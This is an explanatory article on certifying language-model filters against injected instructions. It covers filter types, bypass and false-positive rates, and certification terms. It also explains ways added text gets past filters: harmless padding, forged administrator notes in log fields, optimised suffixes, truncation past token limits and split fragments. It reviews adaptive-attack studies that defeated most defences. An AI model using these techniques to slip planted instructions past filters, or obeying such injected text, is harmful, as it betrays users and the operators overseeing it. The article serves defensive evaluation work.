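# Security certification of language-model content filters against injected instructions

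## What a language-model filter is and what certifying one means

A language-model filter is a language model, large or small, that reads text entering or leaving another AI model and returns a verdict, usually allow or block. Companies put these filters around chatbots and AI agents to stop instructions planted by outsiders and content that the product's rules forbid. Firewall buyers can ask for a certificate, a formal statement from an independent body that the product meets stated requirements. Certifying a language-model filter is difficult because its verdict depends on all the text it reads, and an attacker often writes part of that text.

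A user might ask an AI assistant in a web browser to summarize a page. The page's author may have added a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI reading it to recommend a certain shop. The assistant's model receives the request and the page as one run of text, and it may treat the planted line as another instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that hidden text on a page open in Microsoft's Edge browser steered the Bing chatbot in the sidebar.

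Now the browser's maker adds a filter that reads the page first. If the filter's verdict is "block", the page never reaches the assistant's model, which is called the protected model. The planted line is an injected instruction, which is text that someone without authority puts in a model's input to make the model obey it.

An injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it arrives in material that the model fetches or receives, such as a web page, an email or a code library. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user. Greshake and colleagues note that before their paper, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. A related term, "jailbreak", usually means an instruction that gets a model to drop its safety rules. These terms are not used consistently. For example, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025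 comparison by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses "indirect injections" for role-play and hypothetical questions typed by the user. A certificate of protection against "prompt injection" would therefore need to define the term to be meaningful.

Filters can sit at several points in a system. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists five: the user's input, the documents a system retrieves, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and their results, and the model's output. Input and output filters are the most common. In the browser example, a filter on user input would check only a polite request for a summary. The planted line arrives with the page, so a filter must check retrieved documents or tool results to catch it before the model reads it. An output filter could still catch the attack later, but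 it would be checking a summary that recommends a shop, which may look innocent.

### Three kinds of filter

The smallest filters are encoder classifiers. An encoder converts text into numbers but does not generate text, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score, typically between 0 and 1. Meta's open model Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a current example. In a sample on its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and a stock attempt to cancel the model's instructions scores 1.000. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to the model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, this version takes about 92 milliseconds per text on a data-centre chip and processes at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a long web page must be split into pieces.

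The filter's "malicious" label covers only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not that text is harmful or likely to work. The previous version also had a label for embedded instructions more generally, which Meta dropped because it found that aim "too broad to be useful". If the line on the web page simply asks for a recommendation and never mentions earlier instructions, this filter may not be meant to catch it.

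Other filters generate their verdict as text, because their developers started from a text-generating model and trained it further for the job. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories, from a set of 14 that ranges from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. It is a content moderation filter, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* refers readers to Prompt Guard for detecting injected instructions.

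A more flexible model of this type is gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy written by the developer and the text to be judged, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with conventional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The developer can therefore change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still perform better.

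A developer can also skip the training by describing the task in a prompt and asking a general model for a verdict. OpenAI's Guardrails library does this, using gpt-4.1-mini by default. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* explains that the model compares each tool call and each result with the user's request. If the user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money, the check flags the call. The developer sets the confidence required to flag something, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. A typical check takes about 1.5 seconds, much longer than Prompt Guard's 92 milliseconds, though the two developers measured under different conditions.

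The boundaries between types of filter are not sharp. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, a paper presenting their own company's filters, write that full guard models usually have 2 billion parameters or more, but they also describe a compact classifier made from a text-generating model with half a billion. Dataiku's *Prompt injection detection* offers, under one product name, either a small classifier with an adjustable threshold or any general model as judge. A buyer could not tell from the product name alone which kind of filter a laboratory had tested.

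### Missing an instruction and being swayed by one

The browser's filter can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may misclassify the planted line, which was aimed at the protected model, as ordinary prose. Or the page's author may guess that a filter also processes the page and add text aimed at the filter, so that it returns "allow" when it would have blocked the planted line alone.

The way a prompted judge works helps explain the second failure. In the starter templates from NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, the software inserts the user's text directly into the judge's prompt, a line or two from the question of whether to block it. Like the protected model, the judge must then distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only assess. NVIDIA warns that performance depends strongly on how well the chosen model follows the prompt. Fine-tuning doesn't obviously solve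 this problem. Meta says that Llama Guard 4, because it is a language model, may be open to prompt injection that could "bypass or alter its intended use".

Encoder classifiers don't follow instructions, so an attacker can't instruct one to let an input through, but can still adjust the input until the classifier's score changes. The blog post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* from mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, states that encoder classifiers cannot be jailbroken but that these traditional adversarial attacks may still work on them. Meta likewise lists attacks designed around the filter among Prompt Guard 2's limitations.

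An evaluator needs different test inputs for each failure. To measure what a filter misses, the evaluator collects a wide range of instructions that work on protected models and counts how many get through. To test whether the filter can be swayed, the evaluator adds text to inputs that the filter already blocks. A good result on the first test is weak evidence about the second, because the collected instructions may all have been written without considering the filter.

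### Error rates and the operating point

The bypass rate is the share of attacks, under stated conditions, that the filter lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Developers often publish recall instead of the bypass rate; recall is the share of attacks caught, so the two add up to 100%. For a filter that gives each text a score *s* and blocks at or above a threshold *t*:

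- bypass rate at *t* = attacks with *s* < *t*, divided by all attacks tried
- false-positive rate at *t* = harmless inputs with *s* ≥ *t*, divided by all harmless inputs tried

A higher threshold lets more attacks through and blocks fewer harmless texts. A filter's operating point is the threshold at which someone runs it, and it determines both rates. Either rate means little without the other, because a filter that blocks everything has a bypass rate of zero. Filters that write a verdict may not have an adjustable threshold. In mozilla.ai's software library, the page *Llama Guard* lists no score for that family of models, so the user has no threshold to set.

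Two filters with similar summary scores can perform very differently at a particular operating point. Meta compared two generations of its Prompt Guard filter on a private English benchmark of jailbreaks. One common summary figure, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, was 0.987 for the old version and 0.998 for the new one. At the threshold where each blocked 1% of harmless texts, the old version let through 78.8% of the attacks and the new one 2.5%.

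Even a 1% false-positive rate can mean that many innocent pages are stopped. If the browser assistant reads a million pages a day and 100 of them carry an injected instruction, then at the new version's rates the filter would stop 97 or 98 of those 100, along with about 10,000 innocent pages.

Unit 42 found three commercial products at quite different points on this trade-off. Before March 2025, it sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks through the input filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, each at its strictest setting.

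| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 58 (47%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 11 (9%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 9 (7%) |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them maths questions. The jailbreaks came from a fixed public list, so the figures cover known attacks, not attackers who adapt to the filter. A bypass also doesn't always lead to harm, because the protected model itself refused many of the prompts that got past the input filters. The platforms' output filters caught almost nothing because these refusals left little harmful output to catch.

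Both rates also depend on the texts used to measure them. mozilla.ai's page *Jasper* reports that an open encoder classifier caught 92% of one collection of attacks but also blocked 84% of NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that tests for over-blocking. According to work cited by Datta and Rajasekar, such over-blocking happens because many small classifiers have learned to react to words that are common in attacks, whatever the surrounding sentence means.

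A filter's measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate can depend on how many harmless samples the test includes. A 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports that the default model for its prompted judge caught 98.6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, on 1,000 synthetic samples. The later edition, which uses other data, reports 0% for the same model at the same rate. The later data include only 97 harmless samples, so a single false alarm exceeds 1%, and the 0% is the share of attacks the model caught with no false alarms. The precision that OpenAI reports (the share of blocks that were correct) implies that the model caught at least 95% of the attacks with two false alarms. A certifier who sets a requirement for recall at 1% false positives without specifying the number of harmless samples could therefore fail a filter over two texts.

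### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

If the browser's maker wants more than the developer's word, it can look at test results. Anyone can test a filter by running it on stated inputs by a stated method and reporting what happened. Meta's and OpenAI's figures come from tests of their own filters. Unit 42 is an outside tester, but its parent company sells AI security products.

An audit examines evidence, chiefly records and procedures, against set criteria. An auditor might check whether the developer reruns its tests after each update, who may change the threshold, and what happens when a customer reports a bypass. The auditor can be the company's own staff, a customer or an outside firm. Most audits do not involve attacking the product, so a company can pass one even if its filter lets many injected instructions through.

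Certification is a formal statement by an independent body, based on its review of the evidence, that a product meets specified requirements. The body can later withdraw the statement. The statement covers a target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration that the evaluators examined. For a language-model filter, the configuration has to include the threshold and any prompt or policy text that the filter reads along with its input. Some certificates instead cover a company's management system, meaning how the company works, and do not certify any filter's bypass rate.

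An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a defined range of work. It assesses laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which requires impartiality, competent staff and valid methods. It assesses bodies that certify products against ISO/IEC 17065, which among other things bars the people who evaluated a product from making the decision on its certificate. Under Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating IT security products, commercial laboratories evaluate the products and national schemes issue the certificates. An "accredited laboratory" mark on a test report therefore means only that the laboratory is competent in the kinds of test its accreditation covers, and a report on a filter that performed badly can carry the same mark.

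In government, the same word can also mean a responsible official's approval of a particular system for operation after weighing the remaining risks. The official might approve a browser assistant with an uncertified filter because the assistant only summarises public pages, or reject one with a certified filter because it can also send email.

Neither ISO/IEC 17025 nor ISO/IEC 17065 specifies a bypass rate or a set of attacks. Someone else must write the requirement for the product, and the certificate's usefulness depends on that requirement. An accredited laboratory and certifier could test Llama Prompt Guard 2 against Meta's own definition of an attack and truthfully certify it. The filter could still let through the line hidden in the web page, because Meta's definition covers only explicit attempts to override instructions.

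## How added text changes a filter's verdict

Whoever writes the web page in the browser example controls the text around the planted line as well as the line itself, and the filter computes a single verdict from all the text it receives. The filter's software cuts the page into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a list of numbers, and its layers use a mechanism called attention to adjust each list based on the other tokens on the page. Attention lets the filter take context into account, but it also means that a paragraph at the bottom of the page can change how much a line at the top affects the verdict.

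In an encoder classifier, the last layer condenses the result into one number *z*, the log-odds that the text is malicious. A standard formula converts *z* into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. A filter that writes its verdict can be scored similarly, because a text-generating model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of how such filters fail, Biswas (2026) scored a prompted judge by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token. Some filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) describe an ordinary filter as *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the text and *y* is the verdict. Their own filter first writes an analysis *r* and then computes *y* = *h*(*x*, *r*), so added text can affect the verdict directly or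 through the analysis.

Suppose the filter assigns the page with the planted line log-odds of 3.0, which is a 95% probability of "malicious". The filter blocks the page because its threshold is 50%. The author then adds a paragraph that lowers the log-odds by 3.5. The new total is −0.5, or 38%, so the page passes, although the planted line has not changed.

These numbers are invented, and the threshold matters a great deal. Biswas set the threshold for the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at 0.004 so that it would block about 1% of a set of harmless prompts. The added paragraph would have to lower the log-odds by about 8.5 to get under that threshold. But at the same threshold, the filter blocked 14.5% of a different set of harmless emails and tables.

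### The evaluator's question

For an input *x* that the filter blocks at threshold *t*, the evaluator wants to know whether there is an addition *a*, within a stated set of permitted additions *A*, such that:

- score(*x* + *a*) < *t*, and
- *x* + *a* still does its harm.

The plus sign covers text placed before, after or around the original, wherever the attacker can write. The set *A* needs explicit limits, such as a maximum length, because a filter may withstand one added sentence but fail against ten added pages. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) ask evaluators to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and what the attacker can change. In their spam example, they cap the number of words an attacker may add or disguise in each email, then repeat the test with higher caps to see how quickly the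 filter's performance drops.

The harm condition excludes cases where added text changes the filter's verdict but gains the attacker nothing. For example, an added sentence might lead the filter to classify the page as only quoting an attack, but also lead the protected model to ignore the planted line. To check this condition, the evaluator has to run the input through a protected model, and the result may differ between models. A certifier who wants a statement about the filter alone can drop the condition, which makes the test stricter because every changed verdict then counts as a bypass.

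An ordinary accuracy test doesn't show whether added text can change a filter's verdict because, as Biggio and colleagues point out, it assumes that the inputs a classifier meets in use will resemble the ones collected for the test. For a given input, one successful addition is enough to show that the verdict can change, but even after a thousand failed attempts, the next one might work.

Additions can work for at least four reasons, and a single addition can exploit several of them.

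### Harmless text outweighs the malicious part

Added text could get spam past filters even before they used language models. A simple statistical spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail, and adds up the weights. A sender can lower the total by adding words typical of ordinary mail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews earlier work in which adding a fairly small number of such words got about half of the blocked spam through.

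The −3.5 in the example applies only to that paragraph on that page, because a word has no fixed weight in a language model. The same paragraph might have no effect on another page. There is still a general reason to expect added text to dilute the influence of the existing text. The weights in each attention step sum to one, so every new token takes a share. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the raw scores behind these weights differ by at most δ, no single token among *n* can receive more than e^δ / *n* at the standard softmax temperature of 1. This limit falls towards zero as *n* grows.

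The proof does not establish the length at which a particular filter fails. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small text-generating model, on an input of about 4,000 tokens. The average across its attention components was 5.69, a value that caps any one token's weight at about 7%. The largest was 14.78, at which one token could still receive nearly all the weight. Researchers are also trying to reduce the dilution. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), for instance, tests a method that sharpens attention as the number of tokens grows.

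The content of the added text can matter more than its length. Biswas took harmlessly worded instructions that would hijack a model's task and surrounded them with either a coherent, ordinary document or neutral padding of equal length. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2, an encoder classifier from a security company, gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 inside the document and 0.600 inside the padding. Prompt Guard 2 scored the same instructions near zero with or without surrounding text, so it missed them even before any text was added.

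Added text also seems to affect filters that write their verdicts. Lin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 caught 78.7% of plainly worded harmful prompts but 51.3% of those that disguised the request, for example as fiction or role play. The two groups contain different requests, so the disguise may not account for the whole difference.

An evaluator should therefore test the same attack with different surrounding text. *MINE* (2026) provides 694 short passages and an expanded version of each, averaging 4,032 words, so that a drop in performance can't come from a change of examples. *LongPIBench* (2026) keeps the attack fixed and places it in a research paper's abstract, in the abstract plus two sections, or in the full paper. Defences that worked on the short version weakened as the harmless text grew. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because the defences included measures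 such as delimiters around untrusted text. Both designs add coherent text, so the evaluator also needs Biswas's neutral padding to separate the effect of length from that of content.

### The filter obeys text it should judge

A prompted judge receives its task and the page as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure the database never treats the field's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent mechanism, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The post is about applications in general, but the same applies to a judge built from a language model.

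This weakness affects prompted judges and, to a degree that depends on their training, other filters that generate their verdicts. Encoder classifiers can react in the opposite way. Biswas appended a short text addressed to the filter to about 210 malicious inputs. The prompted judge's average score fell from 0.049 to 0.017. The judge missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. The same text raised Prompt Guard 2's average score from 0.029 to 0.353 and ProtectAI-v2's from 0.176 to 0.666, apparently because its commanding tone resembled that of the attacks these classifiers were trained to recognise.

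This text makes an encoder classifier stricter, but coherent documents lowered ProtectAI-v2's score, so an evaluator who tried only this text would be misled about the effect of additions. To test a judge, the evaluator has to see the complete prompt, including where the software inserts the untrusted text and how it marks the boundaries. The tests should include text addressed to the judge in every position an attacker could reach. If the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the evaluator should read that too, because a changed verdict may begin with a false statement in the reasoning.

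### A search finds text that lowers the score

An attacker with a copy of the filter, or enough chances to query it, can have a computer try many additions and keep those that lower the filter's score, without knowing why they work. The resulting text may look like neither an instruction nor ordinary prose, so an evaluator who writes test cases by hand is unlikely to come up with it.

Any filter trained on data may have this weakness. If anyone can download the filter, an attacker can more easily search for text that changes its verdict, because they can run a private copy as often as they like without the developer seeing the attempts. A hosted filter that returns only "allow" or "block" reveals less per query than one that returns a score. The operator of a hosted filter can also limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious sequences of them.

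Because each word's weight is fixed in the simple spam filter, an evaluator can calculate the worst case by finding which permitted changes lower the total most. When Biggio and colleagues did this for two kinds of spam classifier, their measure of detection at low false-positive rates fell to zero after 30 to 50 changed words. An evaluator can't do the same calculation for a language model, because each token's effect depends on all the others. Searching for changes that bypass the filter gives only a minimum bypass rate, and a better search might find a higher one.

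The evaluator has to record what information the search for added text could use, how many attempts it made and which filter it targeted. Lin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 caught 93 of 100 prompts with computer-optimised endings. The optimisation targeted the chatbot Vicuna, not Llama Guard, so the figure doesn't show how many prompts the filter would catch if the endings were optimised to lower its own score.

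### The filter and the protected model read different content

A filter can correctly classify the text it receives and still let an attack through. Let *F*(*x* + *a*) be the text that reaches the filter after the software has processed the page, and *P*(*x* + *a*) the text that reaches the protected model. An attack succeeds if score(*F*(*x* + *a*)) < *t* while *P*(*x* + *a*) does the harm. If *F* and *P* differ, the attacker may not need to change how the filter scores the planted line.

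Truncation is one reason added text can change a filter's verdict. If the software discards everything beyond Prompt Guard 2's 512-token limit, harmless text placed before the planted line can push it past the limit, so the protected model receives the line but the filter doesn't. In the results, this looks the same as the filter receiving the line and misclassifying it. Biswas ruled out truncation as the cause of the misses in the test of planted instructions, because the longest input had 206 tokens.

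Splitting the page into segments, as Meta recommends, avoids this, but an instruction may then fall across a boundary, or an attacker may spread it over several segments. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) includes attacks spread this way in its benchmark, with fragments that make sense only when the model combines them. More segments also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each segment of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, a page of 20 segments would have an 18% chance. *LongPIBench* tested several segment sizes on existing detectors, including Prompt Guard 2, and found none that gave a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

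Encoding can also cause the filter and the protected model to read different text. The filter may read a page's source code while the model gets the displayed text, or the two may handle unusual characters differently. Email filters have long had a similar problem. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) compared what a mail filter reads with what the recipient sees, and found 186 emails whose senders had inserted characters the recipient could not see into telltale words.

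Short-window encoders are most at risk from truncation and splitting, but encoding differences can affect any filter. The evaluator should compare the exact token sequences that reach the filter and the model it protects, then place attacks at and across the segment boundaries. The target of evaluation must include the software that prepares the text, since a change there can cause the two models to receive different text even if the filter is unchanged. Developers can fix many of these differences with ordinary engineering, unlike the other three causes.

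### Comparison with rule-based filters

Suppose the browser's maker replaced the filter with software that blocks every page containing a phrase from a forbidden list. An evaluator could then establish without running a test that appending text never gets a blocked page through, because text added to the end of a page doesn't remove a phrase that is already there. The evaluator would need to confirm in the code that the software searches the whole page. An exception for pages with a certain notice would break the guarantee, but the evaluator could see that rule and work out its effect.

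Reading a language model's weights doesn't give the evaluator a comparable answer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that, for an idealised class of encoders with no limit on input length, no procedure can always determine whether some input makes an encoder produce a given output. Limiting the length makes the problem solvable in principle, but it remains very hard in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible additions of 20 tokens. These results concern methods that must settle every case, and don't rule out methods that can prove some inputs safe and give no answer on others.

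Some learned filters share the phrase list's useful property. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained malware and spam detectors in which no feature can have a negative weight, so adding content can never lower the score. They warn that the constraint will probably reduce accuracy on most problems, because the detector can no longer count signs of harmlessness in an input's favour. The approach doesn't carry over directly to attention, where the weights must sum to one, so each added token reduces the share left for the rest.

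A certifier could truthfully state that a phrase list will block any page containing a listed phrase, whatever anyone appends to the page. Seeing a language-model filter block the original page isn't enough to support the same claim about that filter. The phrase list's guarantee covers appended text, which leaves *x* in place, but not rewording, which replaces *x* with a different input. Attackers get past rule-based filters all the time. David C advises caution about blocking known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack, and Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of keyword filters. They are right, and a phrase list would probably miss many more injected instructions than a good language-model filter.

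A guarantee that covers only appended text is less useful if attackers can easily reword their instructions. Fleshman and colleagues argue that stopping attacks that add content forces malware authors to do harder work, because they must alter a program without breaking it. An injected instruction is ordinary language, and rewording it may take a minute. Such a guarantee would therefore protect the browser's users less than a similar one would protect users of a malware scanner.

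David C prefers to rely more on fixed rules that limit what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. For example, the browser's maker could disable payments whenever the assistant is handling a page from an unknown source. The assistant then couldn't make a payment, however an attacker reworded the page.

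## How well filters have resisted added text in tests

Appended text defeated a commercial machine-learning filter well before companies began using language models as filters. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get known malware past the product by appending certain strings to the file, without rewriting the malware itself.

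Skylight reported success with about 85% of the malicious files it tried, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the attacker's effort low at either rate.

BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and began rolling out a fix within days. It added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features from each file, changed the model to detect when a few features dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop Skylight's strings, but thought attackers could almost certainly find others that exploited the remaining features. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*,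 Skylight's Ashkenazy said fixing the underlying bias would probably mean choosing new features, retraining the model and validating it rigorously.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the updated product. SE Labs used Skylight's techniques and some others to alter samples of common malware. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every variation, but doesn't give the number of files. The retest is reasonable evidence that the patched product resisted those techniques, but it couldn't settle the disagreement with the CERT Coordination Center about techniques nobody had tried yet.

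### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent language-model defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Their adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

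Six of the defences involve no filter. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the protected model's prompt, while Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change its training. Another defence, MELON, runs the protected model a second time with a different task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls.

The other five are filters. Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard are encoder classifiers. Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public. Data Sentinel gives a language model a small dummy task alongside the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails the task.

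The researchers tested the first four filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as managing a calendar while reading text that an attacker has planted. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For the fixed test, they planted one standard injection template. For the adaptive test, a language model kept rewriting the planted text in response to the agent's behaviour and the filter's score and verdict, for up to 800 attempts per combination. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model:

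| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It scored perfectly against the standard template, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of cases. Even this level of protection roughly halved the number of user tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their limited resistance if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

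Even in the fixed test, the standard template succeeded almost as often with PromptGuard or Model Armor as with no filter. In PromptGuard's case, some of the planted text may have fallen outside Meta's narrow definition of an attack.

The choice of protected model can also make a fixed test uninformative. GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard template every time without a filter, so the attack success rate was also 0% with each of the four filters added. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone, 75% with PromptGuard added and 49% with PIGuard.

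These figures don't isolate the effect of added text because the automated attacker could rewrite the whole planted passage, not just add to it. Nasr and colleagues note that many of the successful passages were not obviously harmful and contained no clear attempt to override the user's instructions. This suggests that the attacks often succeeded because the encoder classifiers failed to detect the instruction in the first place, not because added text reversed a correct classification.

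Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones. The researchers tested it separately, on a benchmark where the attacker tries to make the protected model do a different task. They got past the filter in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

### What human attackers added

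The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked the same kind of agent through a web page, without knowing whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The scenarios covered all the defences tested on AgentDojo, including those that were not filters.

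The comparison favours the humans because many people attempted each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An evaluator who hired a single skilled tester could therefore have missed at least a quarter of the bypasses that the group found. Still, the participants succeeded without seeing the filter's score, which answers the objection that the automated test relies on information real attackers rarely have.

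The share of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a filter. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The people who attempted the two versions may have differed in skill or effort. Nasr and colleagues also warn that beginners and people who resubmit the same text many times can distort such averages.

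They recommend that evaluators tell attackers how the defence works, give them enough computing power to search thoroughly, and use skilled people as well as automated methods. They also ask developers to make their defences easy for outsiders to attack. Evaluators should be wary of automated grading, because the team's own automated attackers sometimes earned high scores without achieving the intended goal. They think an evaluation can do no more than try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, although their own attacks also got past several filters used together.

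Later work supports the general finding but suggests that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies in size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful attack of each kind on several defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard was again among the defences that did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the best of these defences. The adaptive test used only 40 cases per model, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, as running every attack on every case would have required too many resources. The rates therefore give little indication of how often an attack would succeed on a typical input.

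Checking responses with ordinary application code held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2026 test of nine defence set-ups, used an attacking program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but code that checked each response before the user received it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This works when the developer knows what must not appear, such as a particular password. It would not help if a hidden line of text caused a browser assistant to recommend a certain shop.

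### A model that reads attackers' log entries

Security teams have begun to use language models to sort through server logs, which record each request. A model that labels each entry malicious or benign is a filter, and attackers write part of what it reads. When someone probes a website, for example, the log stores the address they requested and the browser name they sent.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested what happens when attackers put messages addressed to the model in these log fields. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each task, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one field of every malicious entry. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then classified the entries, summarised them or recommended a response, depending on the task. The study covered 48 conditions, combining four kinds of added text, four levels of defence and the three tasks.

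In the classification task, plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to label a malicious entry benign, with or without defences. False claims of authority, such as a note that appears to come from a security administrator, led the undefended model to label 68% of the malicious entries benign. Plain commands had no effect on the same kind of entries, so the model could evidently recognise the attacks, and the forged claims changed its verdict.

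The simplest defence, structured prompting, puts each field between labelled markers and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. It cut the figure from 68% to 15%. Pandey and Bhujang then tried two additions to structured prompting. One removes phrases common in injected instructions, and the other restricts the model's answer to a fixed set of options. Both did worse than structured prompting alone against forged authority, at 22% and 33%.

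The margin of error on each figure is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be due to chance. The rise to 33% is less likely to be. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has few answers to choose from, a forged claim shifts more of its decisions to "benign". They did not test that explanation separately.

Averages over all tasks and kinds of text give the opposite ranking. Attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence, 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with phrase removal added and 11.8% with restricted answers added. A certificate based on the average would favour restricted answers, even though attacks using forged authority succeeded against that set-up more than twice as often as against structured prompting alone. An evaluator should report the result for each kind of attack, since a real attacker will use whichever one works.

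A filter's results on one task may not carry over to another. Added text that imitated the log's formatting hid 17% of malicious entries from the undefended classifier but corrupted 96% of summaries. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, but they almost never called the entry benign outright. A test that looked only for a wrong label would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures.

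The study also shows how quickly a list of attacks can go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that plain override commands would succeed against the undefended classifier 92% of the time, but none succeeded against the real model. A filter tested only on those commands would have scored very well even though the attack no longer worked on this model.

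The results come from one model and artificial logs. The attackers could not revise their text after seeing a response, and attackers who can might do better. The main results also omit false-positive rates, although each condition included 80 benign entries. A buyer therefore can't tell from those results whether structured prompting made the model label more harmless entries as malicious.

Two papers from October 2026 measured how added text changes a model's judgments of inputs it had already judged correctly. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found that added text could make each of five guard models clear at least 93% of the harmful items it had flagged. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports that fixed injections changed none of a commercial decision model's correct answers in 10,240 paired tests, but adaptively chosen text changed the model's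 answers on 43% of documents other than those the text was chosen for.

### The strongest results for filters

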